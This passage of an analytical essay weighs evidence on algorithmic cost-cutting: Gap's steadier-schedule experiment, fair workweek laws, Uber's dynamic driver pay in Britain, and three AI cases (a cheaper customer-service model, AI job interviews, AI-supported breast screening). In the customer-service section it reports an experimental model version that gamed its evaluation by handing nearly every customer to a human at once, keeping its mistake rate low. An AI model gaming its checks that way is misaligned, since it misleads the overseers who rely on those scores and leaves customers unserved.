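The journal paper's estimates are based on the group each store was assigned to, whether or not its manager carried out the new practices. If the revenue gain shrinks in proportion to the sales estimate, it comes to about $1.4 million. At the 40% margin from the invented example, Gap would have kept around $550,000 of that, still far more than it spent on extra staff.

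The 2018 report calls the productivity gain statistically significant but gives no margin of error for productivity or sales. With only nine control stores, a new competitor next to one or two of them could noticeably change the result. Three stores weren't randomly assigned, which adds some doubt. Treatment stores also got launch meetings, manager training and focus groups, so some of the improvement may have come from this extra attention.

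The experiment is fairly good evidence that somewhat steadier schedules didn't hurt these stores, and weaker evidence of how much they helped. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* reports a productivity gain of 16.4% after adjusting for how fully stores adopted the practices. That estimate is less reliable because it appears to extrapolate from partial adoption. There is also little other research to check it against; *The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity* (2024) described the evidence on predictable and consistent schedules as very limited.

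### Why steadier shifts might sell more clothes

Sales rose because a larger share of visitors bought something and buyers spent more. Williams and colleagues think this was partly because experienced staff stayed. Overall turnover didn't change, but the people who quit had worked at Gap for 10.8 fewer months on average.

Managers gave more everyday reasons. A worker who came in every Tuesday knew which promotion ran on Tuesdays and which signs to put up. People with regular start times could take the same bus and were late less often. One manager of a medium-sized store said that writing the schedule now took an hour and a half instead of three or four hours.

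Accounts differ on how the stores used less labour. Equitable Growth, which helped fund the experiment, attributes the saving to better punctuality and says scheduled hours weren't cut. But the 2018 report found that stores scheduled workers for about an hour less per week when the new practices were in effect. Hourly workers lose pay when stores use less labour, and about half of the part-timers wanted more hours.

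The other benefits to workers were modest. Center for WorkLife Law (2019) reported few average effects on health and well-being in the same experiment, and the evidence was strongest for sleep quality.

### Why Gap hadn't done it already

Payroll is much easier to measure than the effect of staff on sales. Head office could meet a quarterly profit target by cutting hours and leaving stores to manage with less labour. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of rewarding only what an employer can measure, except that here the employer was misleading itself.

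Store managers noticed the problem, but some people at head office dismissed their complaints about the software as "emotional scheduling", an idea that scheduling-software vendors had promoted. Changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the week-to-week variation in payroll hours, although head office believed that changing customer demand made unstable shifts unavoidable.

Managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which moved promotions after they had posted the schedule. Shipments also arrived on the wrong day or in the wrong quantity. One manager expected 250 boxes and got 11. Another used 70 hours of staff time to prepare for an executive visit that never took place. Better sales forecasts would do little to fix these problems.

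Gap may also have had a more sensible reason for caution, since rolling out the practices everywhere might have required new software and nobody had tested them before. Even after the experiment, Gap cut its notice period from two weeks to ten days outside San Francisco, but it did start moving towards offering extra hours to existing staff before hiring new people.

A company that loses sales has a reason to correct its mistake once it can see it. A better AI system could help by estimating what an experienced seller is worth, which Gap's software ignored. But if the system's objective were profit, it would still leave out a worker's cancelled childcare or unpredictable pay unless these also reduced profit, and the fault would lie in that objective.

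### Laws that require notice

San Francisco and nine other American jurisdictions have tried to make employers bear some of these costs. Their laws usually require 14 days' notice of schedules and extra pay for late changes. In *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?*, Schneider and Harknett (2026) review nine studies of these laws, three of which they co-wrote.

One of the nine studies surveyed 87,123 workers and covered laws in five places. Under these laws, the share of workers with at least two weeks' notice rose by 13 percentage points, and the share whose shift times had changed in the past month fell by 7 points. Cancelled shifts, on-call shifts and usual weekly hours showed no clear change. In Seattle, the share of workers who slept well rose by 11 points.

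Longer notice doesn't necessarily mean steadier work, because a company can post an erratic schedule two weeks early. Records from three large retailers in Chicago, Philadelphia and Los Angeles showed that workers got more notice after the laws took effect, but their days and start times were no more consistent.

Most of the evidence doesn't support critics' expectation that employers would respond by cutting hours or jobs. New York City's law did not reduce fast-food employment, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Do fair workweek laws affect labor markets?* (2025). But Schneider and Harknett cite a study that found a 9-point increase in part-time work across four places, mostly among people who wanted full-time jobs. That study had to assume that people worked in the city where they lived. Another found 12% less hiring in Philadelphia, and a third found that women in Oregon lost some work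 while men gained some.

Many employers also don't comply. In Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers’ and managers’ experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement*, 41% of covered workers said they hadn't received the required extra pay when a shift ran longer than planned, and 68% said they hadn't received the partial pay they were due when a shift was cut short. The laws' effects, good or bad, might be larger if cities enforced them.

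### Scheduling software that helps workers

Scheduling software can also optimise for what workers want. *Optimization Helps Scheduling Nursing Staff at the Long-Term Care Homes* (2021) describes a program used at Toronto's municipal care homes, where nurse managers and clerks had spent up to tens of hours over two weeks making a schedule. With the program, most schedules took less than 15 minutes, and most nurses got the shifts they preferred most. Managers could spend the saved time on residents' care. The homes hadn't systematically recorded absences, so nobody could test whether happier nurses missed fewer shifts.

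Newer research accounts for some of the missing human factors, such as sleep. In *A Participatory Artificial Intelligence Driven Shift‐Scheduling Application for Improving Sleep*, Kubo, Matsumoto and colleagues compared schedules made by an AI app for caregivers in Japan with schedules made by hand. The app produced fewer backward rotations, in which each shift starts earlier than the last, and caregivers got more deep and REM sleep. The four-month study wasn't randomised, and the caregivers' involvement in improving the schedules may explain some of the benefit.

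*Call-Center Staff Scheduling Considering Performance Evolution under Emotional Stress* (2025) proposes a scheduling method that accounts for how stress changes employees' performance over time. A call centre could use it to avoid wearing people out, but only to the extent that their tiredness affects their work.

Explaining a schedule can help too, since managers like Gap's often have to revise what the software produces. In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025), employees of the company Terranova revised optimised schedules by hand or with a tool that explained the effects of each change. They worked faster and produced better schedules with the tool.

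### What managers think of the software

The OECD's 2025 survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States found that firms in most of these countries already commonly use algorithmic management.

Managers often said the tools improved their decisions and made their jobs more satisfying. According to the OECD, they also worried that it was unclear who was accountable for a decision, that they couldn't easily follow the software's logic, and that the software didn't adequately protect workers' health. In *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, took the results as a reason for stronger rules.

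These answers are managers' impressions, and managers may not notice a worker's lost sleep or a customer who leaves without buying. They also cover a broad group of tools, many unrelated to shifts. In Japan, for instance, 32% of managers said their firms used software to monitor workers, 25% to instruct them and 11% to evaluate them, according to the OECD. The most common reason for not having such tools was that they cost too much.

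## Uber's pay algorithm: who bears the change in price and pay

Gap pays its staff for whole shifts, so it pays wages even when a store has no customers. Uber pays its British drivers only from the moment they accept a trip until the passenger gets out, so they aren't paid for the time they spend waiting for a trip. Since 2023 Uber's software has also set the driver's pay for each trip separately from the passenger's price, and neither the driver nor the passenger can see how much Uber keeps from a given trip.

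### One trip under two systems

When Uber launched in Britain, the fare depended on the trip's distance and duration, and Uber took a fixed percentage of it, first 20% and later 25%. In an old example that Uber gave drivers, the passenger paid £10, Uber kept £2.50 and the driver got £7.50. When passengers paid more at busy times, drivers earned more in proportion.

Uber loosened the link between passengers' fares and drivers' pay in stages. In October 2020 it began showing drivers an estimated payment before they accepted a trip. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were workers, with rights such as the minimum wage. Uber then started charging passengers directly and paying drivers separately, and it stopped showing the passenger's fare on drivers' trip receipts. The biggest change came in early 2023 with *dynamic pricing*, which lets the passenger's price and the driver's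 pay vary independently. According to Uber's *Your Guide to Upfront Pricing* (2023), the driver's pay now also depends on how far away the passenger is and how busy the destination is.

The example below uses invented numbers for the same trip on a busy Friday and a quiet Tuesday. The passenger pays the same under both systems.

| | Passenger pays | Driver gets, old system | Uber keeps, old system | Driver gets, new system | Uber keeps, new system |
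|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | £30 | £22.50 | £7.50 (25%) | £17 | £13 (43%) |
| Tuesday | £15 | £11.25 | £3.75 (25%) | £14 | £1 (7%) |
| Both | £45 | £33.75 | £11.25 (25%) | £31 | £14 (31%) |

Under the new system the driver loses £5.50 on Friday and gains £2.75 on Tuesday. The pay is steadier, which some drivers would welcome, but Uber ends up with £2.75 more. The average of Uber's two cuts, 43% and 7%, is still 25%, so it could truthfully say that its average cut per trip hadn't changed.

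Around the start of 2025, Uber began telling British drivers its average cut for the week, but it still doesn't tell them its cut of each trip, and it bars them from asking passengers what they paid. Under its newer terms, the fee ranges from 3% to 49% of the fare, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber reveals that service fees can reach up to 49%* (2025). These terms apply outside London from 2026, and drivers who didn't accept them by January 5 risked losing access to the app, according to TaxiPoint's *DEVASTATING IMPACT*.

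### What drivers' own records show

The best evidence on the change comes from *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, a 2025 study by Binns, Stein and colleagues at the University of Oxford. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. It asked Uber for the data the company held on 258 British drivers, using their right to a copy under data protection law. The drivers shared records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, which included passengers' fares except for a year from February 2022.

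Pay per hour depends on whether waiting counts as work. An employment tribunal said it does, but Uber counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. The table gives hourly pay by both measures for the years before and after dynamic pricing, adjusted for inflation but without deducting fuel, insurance or repairs.

| Average pay per hour | Year before | Year after | Change |
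|---|---|---|---|
| Counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Leaving out waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second suggests that Uber was paying drivers for about 60% of their time before the change and 53% after it. So roughly four-fifths of the drop in hourly pay came from extra waiting, and a fifth from lower pay while working. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had brought in too many new drivers. If they were right, much of the drop could have happened under the old fixed commission.

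Of the 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Those who earned more tended to accept a slightly larger share of the trips Uber offered them. Drivers who joined after the change earned more than existing drivers, which raised the overall average.

Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, as the company had said, but its median cut rose to 29%. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Binns and colleagues also found that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024.

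That 38% probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing. The paper doesn't mention adjusting these amounts for inflation, which was high in those years. The earlier period also includes 2020, when Uber's commission was still 20%. Raising it to 25% would have increased Uber's takings from the same fares by a quarter.

Binns told the BBC, in *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, that the more the customer pays, the less the driver earns per minute. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the researchers grouped trips by the size of Uber's cut. Trips with a large cut will tend to combine high fares with low pay even if fares and pay are unrelated. Grouping trips by fare would be a fairer test.

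### Whether pay became unpredictable

Binns and colleagues also tested whether drivers' experience had lost its value. They trained models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 details, such as its distance and the time of day, then tested them on trips from other years. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, far worse than guessing the average.

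The researchers took this collapse as a sign that dynamic pricing had disrupted what drivers knew about pay. But in their own results, a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on trips from 2024. If pay had lost its connection to time and distance, those older models should have failed too. The score of −54 may therefore reflect an oddity in the 2022 data or an unstable model. By 2024, a model trained on the previous year's trips again worked well.

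A driver's daily income could still have become less predictable, because it depends on how long the driver waits between trips, which these models weren't designed to predict.

### The sample and Uber's reply

The study covers 258 of about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, all of whom had signed up with a group that campaigns against Uber's pay system. Drivers whose pay had just fallen had more reason to sign up, so the sample may exaggerate the drop. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that the drivers may have had more problems with Uber than most. They also say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay and waiting from the effects of changes in traffic, passenger demand or the number of drivers.

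Uber told the BBC that it did not "recognise the figures in this report". It said that British drivers had earned more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025 and that all of them received weekly summaries of their earnings. The £1 billion doesn't contradict the study, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or drivers work longer hours.

Uber's stronger argument is that flexible prices get more trips done. If a passenger is far away, drivers may refuse a trip that pays only for the ride itself, but a higher offer can persuade one to accept. In quiet periods, a lower price can attract passengers who would otherwise stay at home. Uber's guide credits the new system with 500,000 more trips outside London and fewer requests that no driver accepted. It gives no time period or comparison group, so it isn't clear how many of these trips would have happened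 anyway. Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* adds that drivers see more about each trip before deciding, which is a real improvement because they can avoid driving a long way for a short ride.

### The same change in the United States

Uber introduced similar driver fares in many American cities in 2022. In The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), a company spokesman listed factors such as the trip's expected length and demand at the destination, but didn't explain how the algorithm combined them. A Human Rights Watch researcher objected that this secrecy made the pay impossible to check.

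In California, Uber replaced its fixed 25% fee with whatever was left of the passenger's price after the driver's earnings, according to Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app*. Drivers still earned a base amount plus pay for time, distance and busy periods. So Uber can stop taking a fixed share of the fare without changing how it calculates drivers' pay.

Binns and colleagues describe two American projects that resemble theirs. One found that a new pay algorithm at Shipt, a delivery company, affected some workers' pay very differently from others'. The other, FairFare, pools drivers' data to estimate the share of fares that Uber keeps. FairFare influenced a Colorado law that requires ride-hailing companies to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride.

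### The risks that drivers carry

Drivers already bore most of the risk in slow periods under the old system. When demand collapsed during the pandemic, hourly pay swung widely if waiting counted as work, but much less on Uber's measure. Waiting has since increased. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the Oxford study spent more time waiting for a trip than carrying passengers. They also paid for the car, its insurance and any fuel they used between trips.

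Fixing the price of a trip in advance also moves some of the risk of traffic to drivers. The old system paid them for each minute. Under Uber's British rules, a trip planned at 25 minutes now generally pays the same if traffic stretches it to 34, because compensation for a delay starts at ten extra minutes. But drivers usually keep the full price when a trip is faster than expected.

A driver can also lose all income from Uber at once if the company deactivates their account. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations in Europe between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from French drivers. Uber's systems had suspended some drivers on suspicion of fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken detours to inflate the fare. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found that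 no human was involved in these suspensions, or in some permanent deactivations of drivers with low customer ratings.

Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations. Uber called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But that number excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, which Uber says were usually brief. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

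Wrongly accusing a driver of fraud is a capability failure, which better software should make less often. The time drivers spend waiting may instead be an objective failure, one that comes from the goal the software is given. Waiting drivers cost Uber almost nothing and shorten passengers' waits, so software that served Uber's interests perfectly might still keep too many drivers on the road.

### Cost cutting, better matching or market power

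Dynamic pay could cut Uber's costs, since drivers' pay takes up most of the fare. It could also raise output by matching drivers with passengers better. Or it could let Uber use its market power to pay each driver as little as that driver will accept. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, takes the last view and argues that the system continually tests what rates workers will accept. Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the focus was on offering "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. That could mean sending an airport trip to someone who likes airport trips, or offering less to someone who rarely refuses.

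Uber's records of accepted and refused offers could help distinguish these explanations. If the system mainly improves matching, drivers should wait less, travel shorter distances to passengers and complete more trips per hour. If Uber is using market power, drivers who seldom refuse offers or who work where rival apps are weak should get lower offers for the same trip. If Uber is simply cutting costs, all drivers should earn less on comparable trips, with no increase in completed trips.

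The Oxford study found that drivers spent more time waiting after the change, which is evidence against better matching for drivers. Passengers may have got cars sooner, but the study didn't measure that. It did find that passengers paid more, so lower driver pay doesn't seem to have made rides cheaper. The evidence fits market power best, mainly because Uber can add drivers at almost no cost to itself. But without seeing the offers made to drivers, nobody outside the company can show that it pays individual drivers according to what they will accept.

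Comparing cities would also help show how much of the extra waiting came from dynamic pricing and how much from a general rise in the number of drivers. Binns and colleagues treat February 2023 as the start of dynamic pricing, but Uber said in its guide, updated that January, that the change had already begun outside London. If London switched later, researchers could compare its drivers with those in other cities during the gap.

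### Courts and the EU directive

European courts have so far ruled on what Uber must explain about its pay algorithm, not on how much it must pay drivers. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that calculating prices and assigning trips counted as automated decisions about drivers, and ordered Uber to explain how it used their data in its dynamic pay system, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*. The court also refused to let Uber withhold relevant information as a trade secret. That October Uber had to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying in the case of drivers it had dismissed by algorithm, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

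In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange's international arm sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries, including the UK. It argues that dynamic pay itself breaks the European rules on automated decisions, and wants compensation and an order to stop the harm. Oxera, an economics consultancy hired by the claimants, estimated that affected British drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, or £3.44 an hour after inflation (TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026)). The hourly loss is close to the £3.14 in the Oxford study, but this is only modest support because Worker Info Exchange was involved in both studies and they measure from different years. Uber has "categorically rejected" the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

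Employee status could shift more of the risk back to Uber, but recent rulings have favored the company. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected a union's claim that Uber drivers in general were employees (Eurofound, *Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers*, 2026). A French ruling reached a similar conclusion in July 2025 (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, *The EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). The EU's Platform Work Directive requires every member country to presume that platform workers are employees unless the company proves otherwise.

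The directive also gives workers rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Human review could help a driver whose account Uber has blocked, but it is much less useful against a low offer that the driver must accept or refuse within seconds. For pay, the information rights probably matter more, because drivers could use them to compare what Uber offers different people.

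EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia have adopted the required laws, and the fourth country appears to be Lithuania. Unions warn that some of the remaining countries plan to weaken their labour laws. The directive doesn't apply in the UK, where the drivers in the Oxford study work.

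## Three cases where AI saved money or labour and results held up

Uber, UnitedHealth and Klarna drew attention because somebody complained, sued or reported a problem, so cases like theirs can't show that saving money with AI always makes a service worse. In three well-measured cases, it apparently didn't. A food-delivery company replaced an expensive AI model with a cheaper one, a recruitment firm let an AI conduct job interviews, and a Swedish screening programme had one radiologist instead of two read most breast scans. These cases show that such savings are possible, but not how common they are, since companies have little reason to publish savings that went wrong.

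### A cheaper model for the same customers

Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for customer service and wanted a smaller model it could run itself. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe in *CARE* how they trained one, CARE-31B, and tried it with customers in Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Hong Kong and four smaller Gulf states. Many of the researchers work for Keeta.

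They define a successful replacement by three conditions, which must all hold:

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − δ

H(new) ≤ H(old)

K(new) < K(old)

Q is the quality of the service, H is the rate of serious violations such as forbidden actions, K is the cost per conversation, and δ is the loss of quality the company will accept. A cheaper model that breaks more rules fails, however much it saves. The conditions must also hold separately for each set of instructions the model works under, so better handling of late deliveries can't make up for worse handling of refunds. The weak point is δ, because Jiang and colleagues don't give it a value, so a company that picks its tolerance after seeing the results can approve almost anything.

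The test for releasing a new version is more concrete. Each version handles 559 simulated conversations and gets two scores. One is the share of cases in which it takes the required steps and reaches the right outcome. The other is the share of conversations in which an outside AI model, with a separate review step, confirms a mistake. The new version's combined score must at least match that of the version in use. The new version then serves some real customers while GPT-5.4 serves others, and a person has to approve the release. The previous version stays available as a fallback.

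One experimental version showed why a single score isn't enough. It learned to hand customers to a human in its first reply, so it had few chances to make a mistake. Its mistake rate was only 1.88%, but it completed just 15.1% of the simulated cases.

The final version made confirmed mistakes in 1.97% of the simulated conversations, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, but it completed slightly fewer cases correctly (94.1% compared with 96.8%). Its median reply was 27.7% faster. Jiang and colleagues put the saving at 70.5% per service order if CARE-31B replaces GPT-5.4 completely, and 35.8% if it takes half the traffic. The 70.5% seems to be a projection, because Keeta was still splitting customers between the two models in the last period they report. It also leaves out the cost of research and extra operations staff, so the full saving would be smaller.

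The table compares customer satisfaction in that last period, October 5 to 15, 2026. Satisfaction is the share of ratings that were four or five stars out of five.

| Type of problem | CARE-31B compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| All problems | +1.73 points |
| Handover of the meal (the largest group) | +0.97 |
| Late delivery | +4.33 |
| Food quality | +5.87 |
| Refunds and compensation | −3.29 |
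| Order acceptance | −1.78 |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance. Its p-value of 0.47 implies a plausible range from about 3 points worse to 6 points better. The figures for each type of problem rest on even fewer ratings, and Jiang and colleagues call them indicative only. But the drop on refunds and compensation needs more data, because those customers have money at stake. The researchers' definition requires quality to hold up there too, and these ratings can't show whether it does.

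Customers were also less satisfied during the learning period. The first four versions served real customers from late July to early September, with satisfaction 3.1 to 8.0 points below GPT-5.4's. The second version had the largest gap, although it had scored better than the first in the simulated test, so the test did not detect something customers disliked. Keeta could see the gap only because GPT-5.4 was serving other customers at the same time. If it had switched everybody at once, it might have blamed the lower satisfaction on slow couriers or the summer heat.

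Jiang and colleagues chose not to train the model to maximise satisfaction. Most customers leave no rating, and those who do may be judging the courier or the food. Keeping ratings out of the training also makes them more useful as a check, since the model wasn't trained to raise them.

Harm could still go unnoticed if Keeta's rules were unfair. The simulated test measures whether the model follows company policy, so a model that perfectly applied a stingy refund policy would pass. Only the ratings might reveal the problem, and nobody outside the company has to approve a release.

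CARE-31B replaced another AI, whereas Alibaba's AI agent took over chats from human workers. Keeta's human staff still handled the conversations that CARE-31B passed to them. Jiang and colleagues monitored how often that happened but give no figures, so we can't tell from their results whether the staff's workload rose or fell.

### AI interviews for call-centre jobs

In the second case, AI did replace people in part of their work. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, hires customer service workers in the Philippines for large American and European companies. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied 70,884 applications the firm received between March and June 2025. Of the 67,056 eligible applications, they randomly assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

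The AI said at the start that it was an AI, and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. Whether the AI or a recruiter had conducted the interview, a human recruiter reviewed it and the test results and decided whether to offer a job.

| Share of applicants who | AI interview | Human interview | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
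| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% | +12% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% | +18% |
| Still had the job after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% | +17% |

The AI interviews seem to have led to more hires of about the same quality. Recruiters might have made more offers because they were more lenient about interviews they hadn't conducted, but then the extra hires should have done worse. In both groups, about 82% of those who started the job stayed for a month (the third row divided by the second). In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

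(Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says that people who started the job after an AI interview were 6% more likely to stay. In the paper, that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.)

The AI was probably more thorough. Half of its interviews covered at least 10 of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones, partly because recruiters more often ended an interview early when an applicant didn't meet the requirements. PSG's recruiters hadn't expected the AI to do so well. Of those surveyed, 61% predicted worse interviews and 48% predicted that fewer hires would stay. Among applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI.

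The savings are less impressive. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in a low-wage country such as the Philippines, while an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. The firm would recover the set-up cost after about 8,500 interviews at the lowest AI price, but never at the highest. In a high-wage country, where a human interview costs about $6.37, it would recover the set-up cost within 3,000 interviews at all three AI prices they tried.

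Longer waits for job offers also offset some of the time saved on interviews. Among people hired after remote interviews, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a human. A recruiter who had just talked to an applicant could decide quickly, but applicants interviewed by the AI had to wait for somebody to review the interview. The cost estimates don't include this delay, which was borne partly by applicants.

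PSG judges its work by how many people start and stay for a month, so it would notice bad hires but not good applicants it had wrongly rejected, since nobody finds out how they would have done. In the AI interviews, 5% of applicants stopped because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical problems. The results in the table include these people, so the average gain is real, but some of them may have lost a chance at a job.

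Applicants could refuse the AI, and recruiters could turn down anyone it had interviewed, but only PSG could end its use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?*, Jabarian says PSG now uses randomised tests when it deploys its AI. If PSG keeps a group with human interviewers, it should be able to detect a later decline in results.

PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study, Jabarian became its Chief AI Economist, an unpaid advisory position. A month is a short follow-up for judging a hire. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the research, points out that the experiment covers one recruitment provider and mostly entry-level service jobs, and that it doesn't justify letting an AI choose whom to hire.

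### One radiologist instead of two

The strongest of the three cases comes from Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each woman's scans. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual two radiologists.

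According to Springer Medicine, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on those that scored 8 or higher. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so the software never cleared a woman by itself.

After the first 80,000 women or so, radiologists had done 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the other, or about 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1, a reduction of 44%. The trial measured labour, not money, so the budget saving would also depend on the price of the software.

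AI-supported screening also found 29% more cancers over the whole trial, without a significant rise in false alarms, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. But finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening works better, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

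| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass only if the results ruled out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was indeed lower, but a difference of this size could be chance. The results are good evidence that AI didn't make screening much worse, and weaker evidence that it reduced interval cancers.

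Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or never. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would show whether finding them early saves lives.

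The researchers also had a way to notice a serious problem before the final results. They had set a minimum for acceptable safety, which was that screening with AI had to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that it had found 6.1 per 1,000 at the interim check, compared with 5.1 for the usual two radiologists, a difference that was not yet statistically significant. But the minimum was low. Screening with AI would have passed with only 3.1 per 1,000, about 40% fewer cancers than the two radiologists found. The count of interval cancers was the more demanding test, and it was not published until 2026.

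Public bodies and the Swedish Cancer Society funded the trial, so its funders had no software to sell. But the results apply to a particular version of the program, and a clinic that updates its software is using a system the trial didn't test. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with a newer one, which gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. That looks like an improvement, because a second radiologist would read more of these women's scans. The two versions did about equally well on interval cancers.

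### What counting missed cancers changes

A screening programme whose only aim was to cut the number of readings would do better to drop the second radiologist for everyone and not buy the AI. One reading per woman would mean about 52% fewer readings, compared with 44% in the trial, and there would be no software to pay for. But that plan looks better on cost only if you ignore the cancers a single radiologist misses.

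MASAI's limit can be written as a condition on saving money:

minimise the cost of screening, provided that interval cancers < 1.2 × the usual rate

With this condition, a programme can cut readings only as far as the AI and the remaining radiologists can keep interval cancers below the limit. If the AI improves, the programme can save more without exceeding the limit. The condition therefore turns a possible failure of the objective into a question of capability. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem points to the same protection.

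If a programme allowed a 20% rise in interval cancers each time it cut costs, and compared each new system only with the last one, two rounds of cuts could raise interval cancers by 44% (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). Comparing every system with the original standard would prevent this.

Interval cancers are a good check partly because they come to light without anyone complaining. If screening misses a woman's cancer, she will usually see a doctor when she finds a lump, and her diagnosis can be matched with her earlier scan. A customer who gives up on a chatbot leaves no such record. A company could create one by calling a random sample of customers a week later, including those who never came back, and asking whether their problem was solved.

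Even with a good measure, a single clinic could easily miss a rise in interval cancers because it screens too few women. A clinic that screens 10,000 women would expect about 18 interval cancers at MASAI's usual rate. A 20% rise would add three or four, which is less than the ordinary variation between groups of women. Somebody therefore has to combine the figures from many clinics and keep doing so after the trial ends.

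### If the staff leave later

None of the three studies tested what happens when an organisation uses the savings to employ fewer people. The staff who checked the AI's work were also experienced. PSG's recruiters had conducted interviews themselves, and they might become worse at judging applicants after years of only reviewing the AI's conversations. The radiologists had worked in a system where a second reader could catch what they missed. New radiologists who mostly read alone would have fewer chances to learn from what a colleague catches.

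AJMC, a health-care publication, quotes Jessie Gommers, lead author of the final MASAI paper, as saying that AI could let radiologists focus on other clinical tasks, which might shorten patients' waiting times. A health service under pressure might instead cut radiologists' posts, and then have too few radiologists to give high-risk scans a second reading or to take over if the software failed. It could test whether quality holds up after such cuts by reducing staff in some regions first and continuing to count interval cancers in all regions for several years.
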